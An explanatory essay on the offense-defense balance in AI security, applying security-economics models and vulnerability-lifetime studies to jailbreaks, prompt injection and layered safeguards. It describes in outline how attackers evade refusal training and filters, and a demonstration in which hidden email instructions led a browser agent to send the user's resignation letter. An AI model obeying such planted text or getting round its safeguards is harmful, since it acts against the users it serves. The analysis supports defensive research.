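# Do attackers outpace defenders of AI systems? The evidence from security economics

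## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

People who work on AI security often say that attackers of AI systems have an inherent advantage over defenders. The claim is about the offense-defense balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) traces the term to military studies. In 2001, the security engineer Ross Anderson set out the usual argument for an attacker's advantage in computer security, which is that an attacker needs one unfixed flaw while a defender has to find them all.

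The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions, and agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser, email or a code editor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that these systems are vulnerable to traditional attacks on the computers they run on and to attacks that exploit how they learn from data.

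### A flaw, a jailbreak and a planted email

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. In ordinary software, it is usually a programming mistake. Murphy and Stone mention one in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Human reviewers had missed it, but Google found it with the help of AI, and programmers fixed the code before the faulty version reached the public. Such a fix is called a patch. If the faulty version had been released, an outsider who noticed the mistake could have written an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while it has no patch, usually because the maker does not know about it.

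Chat models have another kind of vulnerability. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. These measures are called safeguards. If a user asks for help with a phishing website, a fake page that collects other people's passwords, the model should refuse. If the user reworks the request until the model helps, the reworked input is a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the phishing request as an example and describes jailbreaking as transforming a forbidden request, or changing the model's settings, so that the model complies.

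The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across an email with hidden instructions in the user's inbox and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a patch was to train a new version of the model against this class of attack and strengthen the safeguards around it.

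In these cases the software or the model is the target. A separate debate concerns AI as the attacker's tool. NIST separates the two in a draft guideline of December 2025, which has one area for securing AI systems and another for thwarting attacks that use AI. Popular statements of the attacker's advantage often conflate them. SANS, a company that trains security staff, reports from one of its conferences that "the gap keeps widening in their favor", but it is describing attackers who use AI against defenses that work at human speed. Murphy and Stone also write about attacks made with AI, and argue that companies with old software and few security staff will face more of them as each attack gets cheaper. Neither text is evidence on how hard it is to jailbreak a model or hijack an agent. The two subjects overlap when someone jailbreaks a model to get help with breaking into other computers,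 but how much effort the jailbreak took is still a separate question from how much the model's help was worth.

### Four claims in one

The statement that attackers outpace defenders of AI systems packs together at least four claims, and different facts bear on each.

The weakest claim is the existence claim, that every AI system is vulnerable to some attack. One working attack confirms it for one system, and a mathematical proof could establish it for a whole class. The cost claim is stronger. It is that an attack costs less than the defense that stops it, and testing it means measuring the ratio of the two costs. The trend claim is that this gap is widening, which requires measuring the same costs at several dates. The harm claim is about losses, such as stolen money, leaked data, or dangerous help that someone used.

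If "the defense that stops it" means a defense that stops every possible attack, the cost claim follows at once from the existence claim, because no amount of money buys such a defense when some attack always exists. Nobody holds a bank vault to that standard. Murphy and Stone give the rule that an attack does not happen when a further dollar spent on it is likely to return less than a dollar. They add that a shortage of skilled attackers and the threat of prison reduce the number of attacks further. A defender therefore needs to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Let V be the most an attacker would spend, and D(V) the least a defender must spend so that no attack cheaper than V succeeds. The cost claim is that D(V) is larger than V, and the trend claim is that the ratio D(V)/V is rising. The existence claim is only that some attack remains at some price, however much the defender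 spends.

For passwords, the existence claim can be true while the cost claim is false by an enormous margin. A random password of 40 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, has about 10<sup>79</sup> possible values. One of them opens the account, so an attack exists, but guessing it would take far more computing power than anyone has. Each further character takes the defender almost no effort to add and multiplies the attacker's work by 95. The existence claim also doesn't establish a trend, because it was as true of passwords in 1990 as it is now.

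In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, reports having used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Such a password has about 309 million possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all if nothing limits the number of guesses. This one account proves little about passwords in general, but it shows that an attack can exist without leading to harm.

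The same distinction appears in the literature on AI systems. NIST cites a theoretical result that, so long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behavior, some prompt exists that will trigger it. On its website, NIST also presents a proof by Vassilev that some prompt can always defeat an AI system's defenses, whatever they are. Both results support the existence claim, at least for models that fit their assumptions, but neither estimates the cost of finding the prompt. Vassilev's proof does not show how to find it, and it allows that a system could be hardened until it is no longer easy to exploit. NIST's taxonomy similarly says that testing before release can close off many routes, so that an attack takes more than would-be attackers are willing or able to put in. OpenAI concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to raise the cost of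 exploitation. The company has an interest in framing the matter this way, and its post gives no figure for what an attack costs. Its position is still consistent, because a developer can fully accept the existence claim and dispute the other three.

An attack can also fool the model without harming the user. Suppose the email agent may draft messages but cannot send them until the user clicks. The planted instruction may still fool the model, but the chief executive receives nothing as long as the user reads the draft before clicking. NIST suggests that designers assume injections will happen wherever a model reads untrusted material, and that they limit what the model can do.

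Losses also depend on how many people attack, how often they succeed and what each success is worth, so they can rise even as attacks become more expensive. A company that lets an agent pay invoices increases its possible loss even if the model's defenses stay the same. Costs depend on how many people share them, since one filter protects every user of a model and anyone who hears of a reusable jailbreak can use it. The cost ratio may therefore differ depending on whether it is calculated per attack or per system, and any figure for it has to be labeled accordingly.

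### Why a break is easier to observe than security

Herley's paper starts from the fact that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system with no known successful attacks may still have a flaw that nobody has found. If someone predicts an attack without naming a date, an attack would confirm the prediction, but the absence of one can't refute it, because the attack could still come later.

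Herley concludes from this that no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require a system that lacks the measure and is nevertheless secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. A single break, however, refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient. New attacks can therefore justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can justify removing one, so the list of countermeasures only grows. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Following it for 100 accounts with passwords of modest strength would require memorizing 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π.

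If defenders cannot discover which of their measures are useless, their spending will include waste, and the defender's side of the cost ratio will be too high.

None of this means that attackers win. Herley's argument is about what people can observe, and it weakens the case for confident pessimism as much as for confident reassurance. The prediction that a model "will be broken eventually" can never be proved wrong. Herley also quotes a textbook principle that attackers can and will use any means available, and points out that not everything that can happen does. Inferring "will" from "can" amounts to inferring the harm claim from the existence claim.

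Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions and the outcome that would count against a claim. "This model is unsafe" can't be tested as stated, but "A skilled team with ordinary user access will find a working jailbreak within 100 hours" would be refuted if the team found none in that time. Claims about harm are harder to test. If one user in a million falls victim to an attack each year, Herley estimates that comparing protected and unprotected users would probably require watching millions of people for several years.

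*Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats the asymmetry as less of a problem and proposes that security claims develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. There would then be reason to trust a safeguard that had survived serious attempts to break it, but only if someone had recorded the failed attempts.

### Which attempts reach print

Successful attacks are probably more likely to be published than failed ones. A success shows that an attack can work, but a failure may reflect a strong defense, a weak attacker or too little time, so few readers would learn much from it. Unpublished failures are hard to count directly.

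The nearest available figures are counts of papers on attacks and defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues, and several leading machine-learning conferences had more papers on defense than on attack. These totals depend a good deal on the choice of reviews. A review of attacks by people who cannot see inside the model cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while a review of mathematically guaranteed resistance to attack cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers.

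These counts support the suspicion of bias only indirectly, because an attack paper may report a weak attack and a defense paper a strong defense. Zhang's explanation for the counts is more informative. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, but reviewers expect a defense to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models less useful. Companies also have reasons to keep their protections private, so a defense that works may never be published.

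Some distortions make attacks look less successful than they are. Criminals have good reason to keep working exploits secret, and companies may prefer not to disclose breaches. New defenses often look very strong in the papers that introduce them, then fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. NIST notes this pattern, and laboratory attacks have repeatedly confirmed it. On balance, the public record probably overstates how easily attacks succeed, but nobody has measured by how much.

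Published success rates can also mislead because researchers count successes differently. The attack success rate can be the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The higher score came from drawing 392 responses to each forbidden request and judging the most promising one, and the lower score came from drawing a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 98%. Researchers can infer from the 98% that an attack almost certainly exists, but to estimate what it costs they need the 1% and the price of a try.

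Chouldechova and colleagues also found a problem with the requests. One widely used set of supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, so a model that answered it counted as broken although it had violated no reasonable rule. They also note that much red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, shows that a weakness exists and was never meant to measure anything.

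The available kinds of evidence therefore differ in which of the four claims they can test.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models of attack and defense | The conditions under which extra spending helps one side more | Cost and trend, as predictions |
| Lifetimes of software vulnerabilities | How long flaws survive and whether the supply runs down | Trend |
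| Records of exploitation and patching | Which flaws attackers use and how quickly makers fix them | Trend; harm, in part |
| Bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities) | What makers pay for a flaw and how many flaws arrive | Cost, trend |
| Exploit prices | What buyers offer for a working exploit | Cost, trend |
| Laboratory attacks on published defenses | Whether a defense fails against an attack designed for it | Existence; cost, if the researchers record their effort |
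| Timed attacks on deployed models | Hours and money spent before a break | Cost; trend, if testers repeat them |
| Tests of agents and reports of incidents | Success per attempt, and losses in actual use | Existence and cost from tests; harm from incidents |

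## Theory: when an attacker has the advantage and when it disappears

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) put numbers to the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw. Without numbers, that argument doesn't show how much either side must spend. Later models change some of Anderson's assumptions, and the attacker's advantage depends heavily on which assumption is changed.

### A million bugs

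Anderson imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with 1 million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and information from allied governments, which Anderson counts as 10 million hours of testing a year.

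The product has so many bugs that a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one a year and Brian finds about 10,000. But finding a particular bug takes a billion hours on average, and Brian has put in a hundredth of that, so the chance that his 10,000 bugs include Paddy's is about 1%. Anderson's paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from its inputs. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, repeats the example with 10,000 hours for the attacker and 100,000,000 for the defender, and 100,000 bugs and 10% are correct for those inputs.

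The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's point. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times out of 100. Anderson concludes that even an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex, because different testers find different bugs.

The example also gives a value for the cost ratio D(V)/V if both sides' effort is measured in hours. After D hours of testing, the chance that the defender has missed a given bug is e<sup>−D/1,000,000,000</sup>. Suppose the defender will accept a 5% chance that the attacker ends the year with an unfixed bug. Against Paddy's 1,000 hours, the defender needs about 3 billion hours, or 3 million for each hour of attack. Against an attacker with 1,000,000 hours, the defender needs about 9.9 billion, or 9,900 for each hour of attack. The defender needs far more hours than the attacker in both cases,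 but the ratio falls steeply because a thousandfold increase in attack requires only about a threefold increase in defense.

Microsoft also has to fix the flaws Brian finds. He would send about 27 reports a day, and Anderson expects Microsoft to start ignoring them. A government may prefer to keep a flaw secret. In Anderson's example, a US agency that finds a Windows flaw can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

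Anderson gives three ways a defender might overcome the attacker's advantage. One is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy, the attacker, then needs about 100 helpers to find one useful bug a year, which makes the attack a hundred times as expensive. But Brian, the defender, still has only a 1% chance of knowing that bug, even though he does 100 times as much work as the whole group.

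A single fix may also remove many bugs. If half of the security-critical bugs are stack overflows, a kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) might eliminate all the overflows. In his textbook, Anderson treats flaws that share a remedy as, in effect, a single vulnerability. He adds that programmers took years to bring stack overflows more or less under control, and that new kinds of flaw kept appearing.

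The remaining way to remove the attacker's advantage is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to test thoroughly. As a rough calculation, suppose that part contains a thousandth of the code and a thousandth of the bugs, and that both sides concentrate their testing there, so that each bug turns up 1,000 times as often. Paddy still finds one bug a year, but the chance that Brian has missed it falls from 99% to about 1 in 22,000. Anderson doubted that software companies would build such systems, because a small, strict core makes work harder for the developers whose applications attract buyers to the platform.

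### More effort on both sides

Anderson holds the two budgets fixed. If both instead grow by the same factor x, and the defender tests and fixes before the attacker starts, the attacker finds about x bugs a year. The defender has missed each of them with probability e<sup>−x/100</sup>. The attacker therefore has about x·e<sup>−x/100</sup> usable bugs.

The expected number of bugs the attacker finds is about 1 at x = 1, peaks at 37 at x = 100, and falls to 0.05 at x = 1,000. About 45 of the original million bugs remain in the product at x = 1,000, so the existence claim is still true, but an attacker who tests for 1,000,000 hours has only about one chance in twenty of finding any of them. To reach x = 1,000, the defender needs 10 billion hours of testing a year, the work of about five million full-time testers, which only automation could supply.

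Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe the same rise and fall in a simpler model. A system has N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can then expect to hold A(N − D)/N zero-days. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one vulnerability, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. Extra investment on both sides therefore favors the attacker at first and the defender later. They compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is worth much less than half of a complete one, because invaders can go around it.

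They also give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point can hold it. Second, enough spending covers every point. Third, at some lower level of spending, the attacker can exploit a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at any point.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors get in one another's way before they can cover every path to the target. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100, so growth on both sides helps only the attacker. An AI system is like a product with a million bugs if its defender can eventually cover every attack, and like a ship under missile fire if not.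 It is far from obvious that a defender can cover every attack on a model that accepts any text.

The calculation also assumes that attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities independently. If they tend to look in the same places, the defender is more likely to have already fixed the vulnerability the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may produce more of this overlap than human testers, which would favor the defender. The size of the effect depends on how often one party rediscovers a vulnerability that another already holds, a rate researchers have measured for ordinary software.

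A more serious difficulty is that real bugs vary in how hard they are to find. Anderson's textbook reports that in large systems the chance of a failure on the t-th test falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. Researchers first saw this in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and many later studies confirmed it. This pattern can arise when testing removes the easy bugs early and leaves many that are hard to find.

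Under this law, an attacker who searches for A hours finds about kA/D bugs if the defender has already tested for D hours. If A and D grow in proportion, this number stays the same, whereas the equal-bugs model predicts that it rises and then collapses. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* argues similarly that making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. Publishing a program's source code, for example, would make each hour of testing more productive for both sides and leave the balance between them unchanged.

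Products also gain new bugs. Suppose programmers add 10,000 a year to Anderson's example. Brian's 10,000 discoveries a year then only keep the total at a million, and Paddy still finds one a year. If both sides test 1,000 times as much, the total settles at about 1,000 bugs, and Paddy still finds one a year. But Brian now takes about five weeks on average to find the same bug, instead of 100 years. More testing on both sides no longer reduces the number of bugs the attacker finds, but it makes each one much less useful to an attacker who needs time to exploit it.

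Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this limit. They expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if tools can find a large majority of the vulnerabilities in a system, faster than developers introduce new ones. Murphy and Stone object that fixes can themselves create vulnerabilities and that many organizations will never spend enough to reach the part of the curve that favors defenders. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If the attacker's testing grows a thousandfold and that of Brian, the defender, stays the same, the attacker ends the year with about 990 usable bugs.

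### Whether repair can ever finish

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines when testing and repair are enough to protect an AI system. The paper models an attack as a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the documents and tools the system can access.

In one model, the number of possible attacks is fixed at N and testing proceeds in rounds. In each round, testers have a probability of at least ε of finding any given attack that still works. Developers block every attack the testers find, and no later change makes it work again. A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>. The probability that at least one of the N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their individual survival probabilities, so it is at most N(1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>.

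Under a slightly looser form of the bound, the chance that anything remains unrepaired after ln(N/δ)/ε rounds is at most δ. With N = 10,000 attacks, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 (99% confidence), that is 277 rounds. With 10 billion attacks it is 553, so a million times as many attacks only doubles the number of rounds.

This looks very favorable to the defender, largely because a fixed ε assumes more testing as the number of attacks grows. If testers have a 5% chance of discovering each attack in a round, they find about 500 attacks out of 10,000 in the first round, or 500 million out of 10 billion. If they instead try one random attack per round and each repair stops only that attack, as when a developer blocks one wording of a jailbreak, clearing 10,000 attacks takes about 98,000 rounds on average. The average drops to about 519 rounds if the attacks belong to 100 equal families and each repair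 closes a whole family, as when a developer removes the weakness behind a hundred wordings.

The assumption that repairs last is also strong. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can disrupt a model's safeguards, and that keeping an old attack in a test collection doesn't ensure the model still resists it. Developers have to rerun the old tests after every change.

The set of attacks may also keep growing. When developers let models accept longer prompts, they made it possible to jailbreak a model by filling a prompt with examples of the forbidden behavior. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list and the developer defends against one more in each round. Every attack eventually stops working, with attack number 500 blocked by round 500, but after any number of rounds the attacker can still use the next one on the list.

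Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of safeguards stops every attack is consistent with this, since every defense in the sequence is incomplete. But the proof does not account for the limited time each attack works. If testers have a 5% chance per round of discovering a given new attack, the attack has about a 1% chance of going undiscovered for 90 rounds. The attacker can always look for another, but each search takes effort.

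Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how long the resulting exploit works. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan let the defender choose m, the rate at which it finds and removes vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, and μ, the rate at which it makes repairs after a break-in. The attacker observes both before deciding how hard to search, which makes this a Stackelberg model, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

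The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the exploit works, so a successful break-in is worth v/μ on average. Let r be the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort and c the cost of that unit. The attacker has no reason to search once m × μ reaches vr/c. Majumdar and Chavan set v to 4 and both r and c to 1, so the threshold is 4. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker searches and has a 50% chance of breaking in. Doubling the speed of repair lowers this chance to 29%, and quadrupling it makes the attacker give up, even though the defender is no better at finding vulnerabilities in advance.

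In another of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks are eight times cheaper and the defender does best by spending all the extra money on repair. The defender's total cost, including losses, is then 4.10, against 6.57 for a defender who can pay only for earlier discovery. They didn't fit these illustrative numbers to data on real attacks. They also show that stopping every attack may cost more than it saves, in which case a sensible defender accepts some break-ins.

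The argument for fast repair holds only if the attacker's gains build up over time. It does not hold when a thief copies a database in the first minute or a user needs one dangerous answer from a chat model, because both get most of the value before any repair. The attacker must also care about profit, as many criminals do but some governments and ideologues may not.

### Several layers of defense

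Developers can also layer defenses, for example by combining a chat model's refusal training with filters. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) calculates how much protection such layers add. The paper is about AI agents that attack computer networks, but the same arithmetic applies to any layered system.

Most automated attacks today repeat one technique, so a defense that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn instead considers attempts that differ enough to succeed or fail independently. If an attempt gets past each layer of defense with probability p, it gets past n layers with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For a small probability L of at least one breach, the attacker needs about L/p<sup>n</sup> attempts. With p = 0.05, each added layer multiplies the number of attempts needed by 20, so a 1% chance of a breach takes 80 attempts against 3 layers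 and about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> against 15.

Almost all of this protection disappears if the attacker can learn, so that after beating a layer once they know how to beat it from then on. Each layer then takes (1 − p)/p failed attempts on average, and the whole system takes n(1 − p)/p. Going from 3 layers to 15 raises the average from 57 failures to 285, which is only a fivefold increase for five times as many layers.

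Detection makes the layers valuable again. Suppose the defender has a chance d of noticing each attempt, and then removes the attacker and repairs every broken layer. Lohn calculates the chance of getting through unnoticed as (1 − d)<sup>n(1−p)/p</sup>. With d = 0.05, about 5% of campaigns succeed against 3 layers, so 100 campaigns almost certainly include a success. Against 15 layers, fewer than one in two million succeed, and Lohn concludes that even 100,000 campaigns would have less than a 5% chance of producing a breach.

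Lohn's formula understates the danger because it treats every campaign as if it needed the average number of attempts. Some attackers get lucky and break a layer on the first or second try, and they are the most likely to escape notice. On each try, the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 4.75% chance of failing and being noticed. The attacker therefore breaks each layer before being noticed about 51% of the time. At that rate, about 13% of campaigns get through 3 layers unnoticed, and about 1 in 22,000 get through 15.

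| With p and d both at 5% | 3 layers | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts for a 1% chance of a breach | 80 | about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Average failed attempts by an attacker who learns | 57 | 285 |
| Campaigns that succeed unnoticed, by Lohn's formula | 5.4% | 0.00004% |
| Campaigns that succeed unnoticed, allowing for luck | 13% | 0.004% |
| Chance of a success in 100 campaigns, allowing for luck | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
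| Chance of a success in 100,000 campaigns, allowing for luck | over 99.9% | 99% |

Fifteen layers are therefore not enough against 100,000 campaigns. The defender would need about 22 to bring the chance of a breach below 5%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since modest improvements in defense offset very large increases in attack. With 15 layers, raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% lowers the chance of a breach in 100,000 campaigns from 99% to about 1%.

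According to Lohn, if attackers pass each layer twice as quickly and defenders detect them twice as quickly, a given attack is as likely to succeed as before, although attackers can launch more attacks in the same time. If only the attackers become twice as fast, the defender needs twice as many layers to keep the chance of success the same.

These figures depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand exploits a weakness that all the layers share. An attacker who can't learn then needs about 10 attempts for a 1% chance of a breach, whether there are 15 layers or 50. With 3 layers the attacker needs about 9, so the extra layers add almost no protection. If the developer of an AI system builds the input filter, the chat model and the output filter from similar models trained on similar text, one way of disguising an attack may well get past all three. A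 limit on what an agent is allowed to do, such as a rule that it can't send email without the user's approval, is more likely to fail for different reasons.

Detection can also fail when an attacker practices in private on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run, because no defender sees the failed attempts. Lohn leaves out attackers who share what they learn, reasoning that defenders might be listening. But people do publish jailbreaks, and a published one lets the next attacker skip the failed attempts. Lohn's theoretical model also leaves out a benefit to the defender, which is that a repair made after one campaign may stop other attackers who rely on the same flaw.

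### Defenses that attackers learn to evade

Lohn assumes that the strength of each layer stays constant, and Majumdar and Chavan assume that repairs last. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, instead assumes that attackers study the defenses they face and make them less effective. If a defender becomes good at detection, attackers invest in evasion, and if a defender becomes good at sorting alerts, attackers flood the defender with them. Bono writes about ordinary cybersecurity in which both attackers and defenders use AI, but the same could happen to a model's safeguards once many people have had time to probe them.

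In Bono's formula, an attacker's investment makes attacks more potent and also lowers the value of each unit of defense. The second effect is the adversarial discount. To isolate this effect, suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time against an organization with no AI-based defense. The organization then buys enough to cut the success rate to 2.2%. If the attacker learns to evade four-fifths of that defense, the rate rises to 7.7%. Learning to evade would gain the attacker nothing if the organization had no such defense, so the defender's spending gives the attacker a reason to invest in evasion.

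Bono compares the two sides with an arms race ratio, which is the effect of one more unit of attack on the chance of a breach, divided by the effect of one more unit of defense. When the ratio is above 1, an extra unit helps the attacker more than the defender. The ratio rises as the defender invests more, which is the opposite of what Garfinkel and Dafoe expect at high levels of investment. This rise is weaker evidence for the attacker's advantage than it appears, because part of it would occur even if attackers never adapted. In this formula, the first units of defense do the most good. The ratio also compares units of deployed AI, which may cost the two sides very different amounts.

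More defense still helps at any given level of attack. In the example above, doubling the defense after the attacker has learned to evade it lowers the attack's success rate from 7.7% to 4.8%. As defense grows, attackers first spend more because there is more to undermine, then spend less once the defense is strong enough to make attacks unprofitable. Attackers may give up on AI at moderate levels of defense if defenses lose their value slowly, but both sides keep spending heavily if defenses lose it quickly.

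Much of Bono's paper concerns organizations that must protect many attack surfaces, or routes by which an attacker might enter. If the arms race ratio for a single surface is 0.5, which favors the defender, dividing a fixed capacity to analyze threats among 20 surfaces raises the ratio to 10. If everything the defender learns on one surface also improves detection on the others, the ratio returns to 0.5, however many surfaces there are. Even if only half the information carries over, the ratio for 20 surfaces is about 0.95.

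For AI developers, this would mean using a jailbreak caught in one product to protect their other products, and sharing it with competitors. Bono expects companies to share too little, because each bears the burden of its own sharing while everyone benefits. This is an economic argument that Bono doesn't derive from the model.

Erosion would also undo most of the protection in Lohn's first calculation. If attackers learn enough about 15 layers to raise their chance of getting through each one from 5% to 50%, they need about 330 independent attempts for a 1% chance of a breach, down from 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

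Repeated testing could settle Bono's disagreement with Majumdar and Chavan. If repairs last and cover whole families of attacks, equally skilled testers should need more time to break each new version of a system. If attackers wear defenses down, a safeguard that stops nearly every attack at release should stop fewer as people learn how it works, until its developer changes it. NIST has observed that new defenses often fail against attacks their designers hadn't foreseen, which fits Bono's account better. But a defense in a research paper usually stays as published, while the developer of a deployed model can keep repairing it.

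## How long software vulnerabilities survive

Attackers should run out of bugs sooner if all bugs are equally hard to find, as in Anderson's example, than if some are harder to find than others, as in IBM's mainframes. Records of ordinary software can help show which case is more realistic. If the supply of bugs is running down, vulnerability reports should become rarer in code that programmers change only to make repairs.

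### Whether the supply runs down

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for a decline in the rate of vulnerability discovery in a US government database and didn't find a convincing one. In four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, discoveries per quarter showed no significant downward trend. Rescorla also grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

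Pooling all the vulnerabilities produced a decline, but exaggerated it, because flaws that entered late in the study could be observed only for a short time. The pooled curve implies that half the flaws are found in about 2.8 years. Rescorla's paper gives this half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 years in another.

Rescorla then asked whether a defender who finds a flaw should publish it. Publication exposes everyone who hasn't installed the patch to attack, while an unreported flaw does harm only if an attacker also finds it. Let p be the chance that an attacker does, C<sub>pub</sub> the cost of attacks after publication, and C<sub>priv</sub> the cost of secret attacks before publication. Publishing reduces the expected loss only if p(C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) is larger than C<sub>pub</sub>. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, p is close to zero and publishing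 does more harm than good. Even if attackers eventually find every flaw at the pooled rate, the harm comes later and is therefore discounted. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cost at least 12% more than discovery by a defender for publishing to reduce the expected loss.

However, the evidence for an endless supply is weak. Two of the four releases had only 39 and 51 known vulnerabilities, too few to reveal a gradual decline. Rescorla also couldn't measure how many people were searching. If twice as many people search a supply that has shrunk by half, the number of discoveries stays the same.

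Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, used more precise records from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced each vulnerability through the project's history to the release that introduced it. Of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already present in the first release they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model fitted to the reports, they estimated that about 68% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the period.

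The decline was slow. Half of the reported old flaws took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median is longer because some were still undiscovered. Old code also remained important, since at least 61% of the lines in the last release had not changed since the first.

Ozment and Schechter criticized Rescorla's database because it can omit older versions that a flaw affects, which makes the flaw look younger than it is. But Rescorla had noted that such errors exaggerate depletion, so they don't easily explain why he found so little of it. OpenBSD may have been better maintained than the other systems. Its developers had done a long security audit before the study began, so a decline in OpenBSD doesn't show that less careful projects would see one.

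In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) counted vulnerability fixes instead of reports. If the remaining vulnerabilities were becoming scarce and hard to fix, programmers should fix fewer each year. The fix rate for Apache's web server peaked in 2005 and was roughly level from 2007, while the rate for Tomcat, another Apache server, rose. The rate for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, appeared to fall by 93%, from about 1.4 fixes a day to fewer than 0.1, but its programmers were moving to a new code repository, and the old one was recording fewer changes of every kind. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that the supply of easily fixed vulnerabilities was not running out.

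This is compatible with the decline in OpenBSD, because Ozment and Schechter followed a fixed set of old flaws, whereas the programmers at Mozilla and Apache kept adding code, and new flaws with it. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, found both effects in the same products. They extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added data on 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code mostly fell from one release to the next, although part of that fall may reflect flaws in recent releases that nobody has found yet. Old code was getting safer, but the code that was new in each release showed no steady improvement.

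### How old a vulnerability is when someone fixes it

The largest measurement of vulnerability lifetimes, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The researchers estimated the time between the change that introduced each flaw and the change that fixed it, and checked their method against 1,171 cases in which the introducing change was already known. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Another large study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, found that half of the flaws it examined went unfixed for more than a year.

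Short vulnerability lifetimes don't by themselves make a product secure. The median vulnerability lasted 308 days in Firefox and 477 in OpenBSD, but Shi and colleagues found that Firefox had roughly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD.

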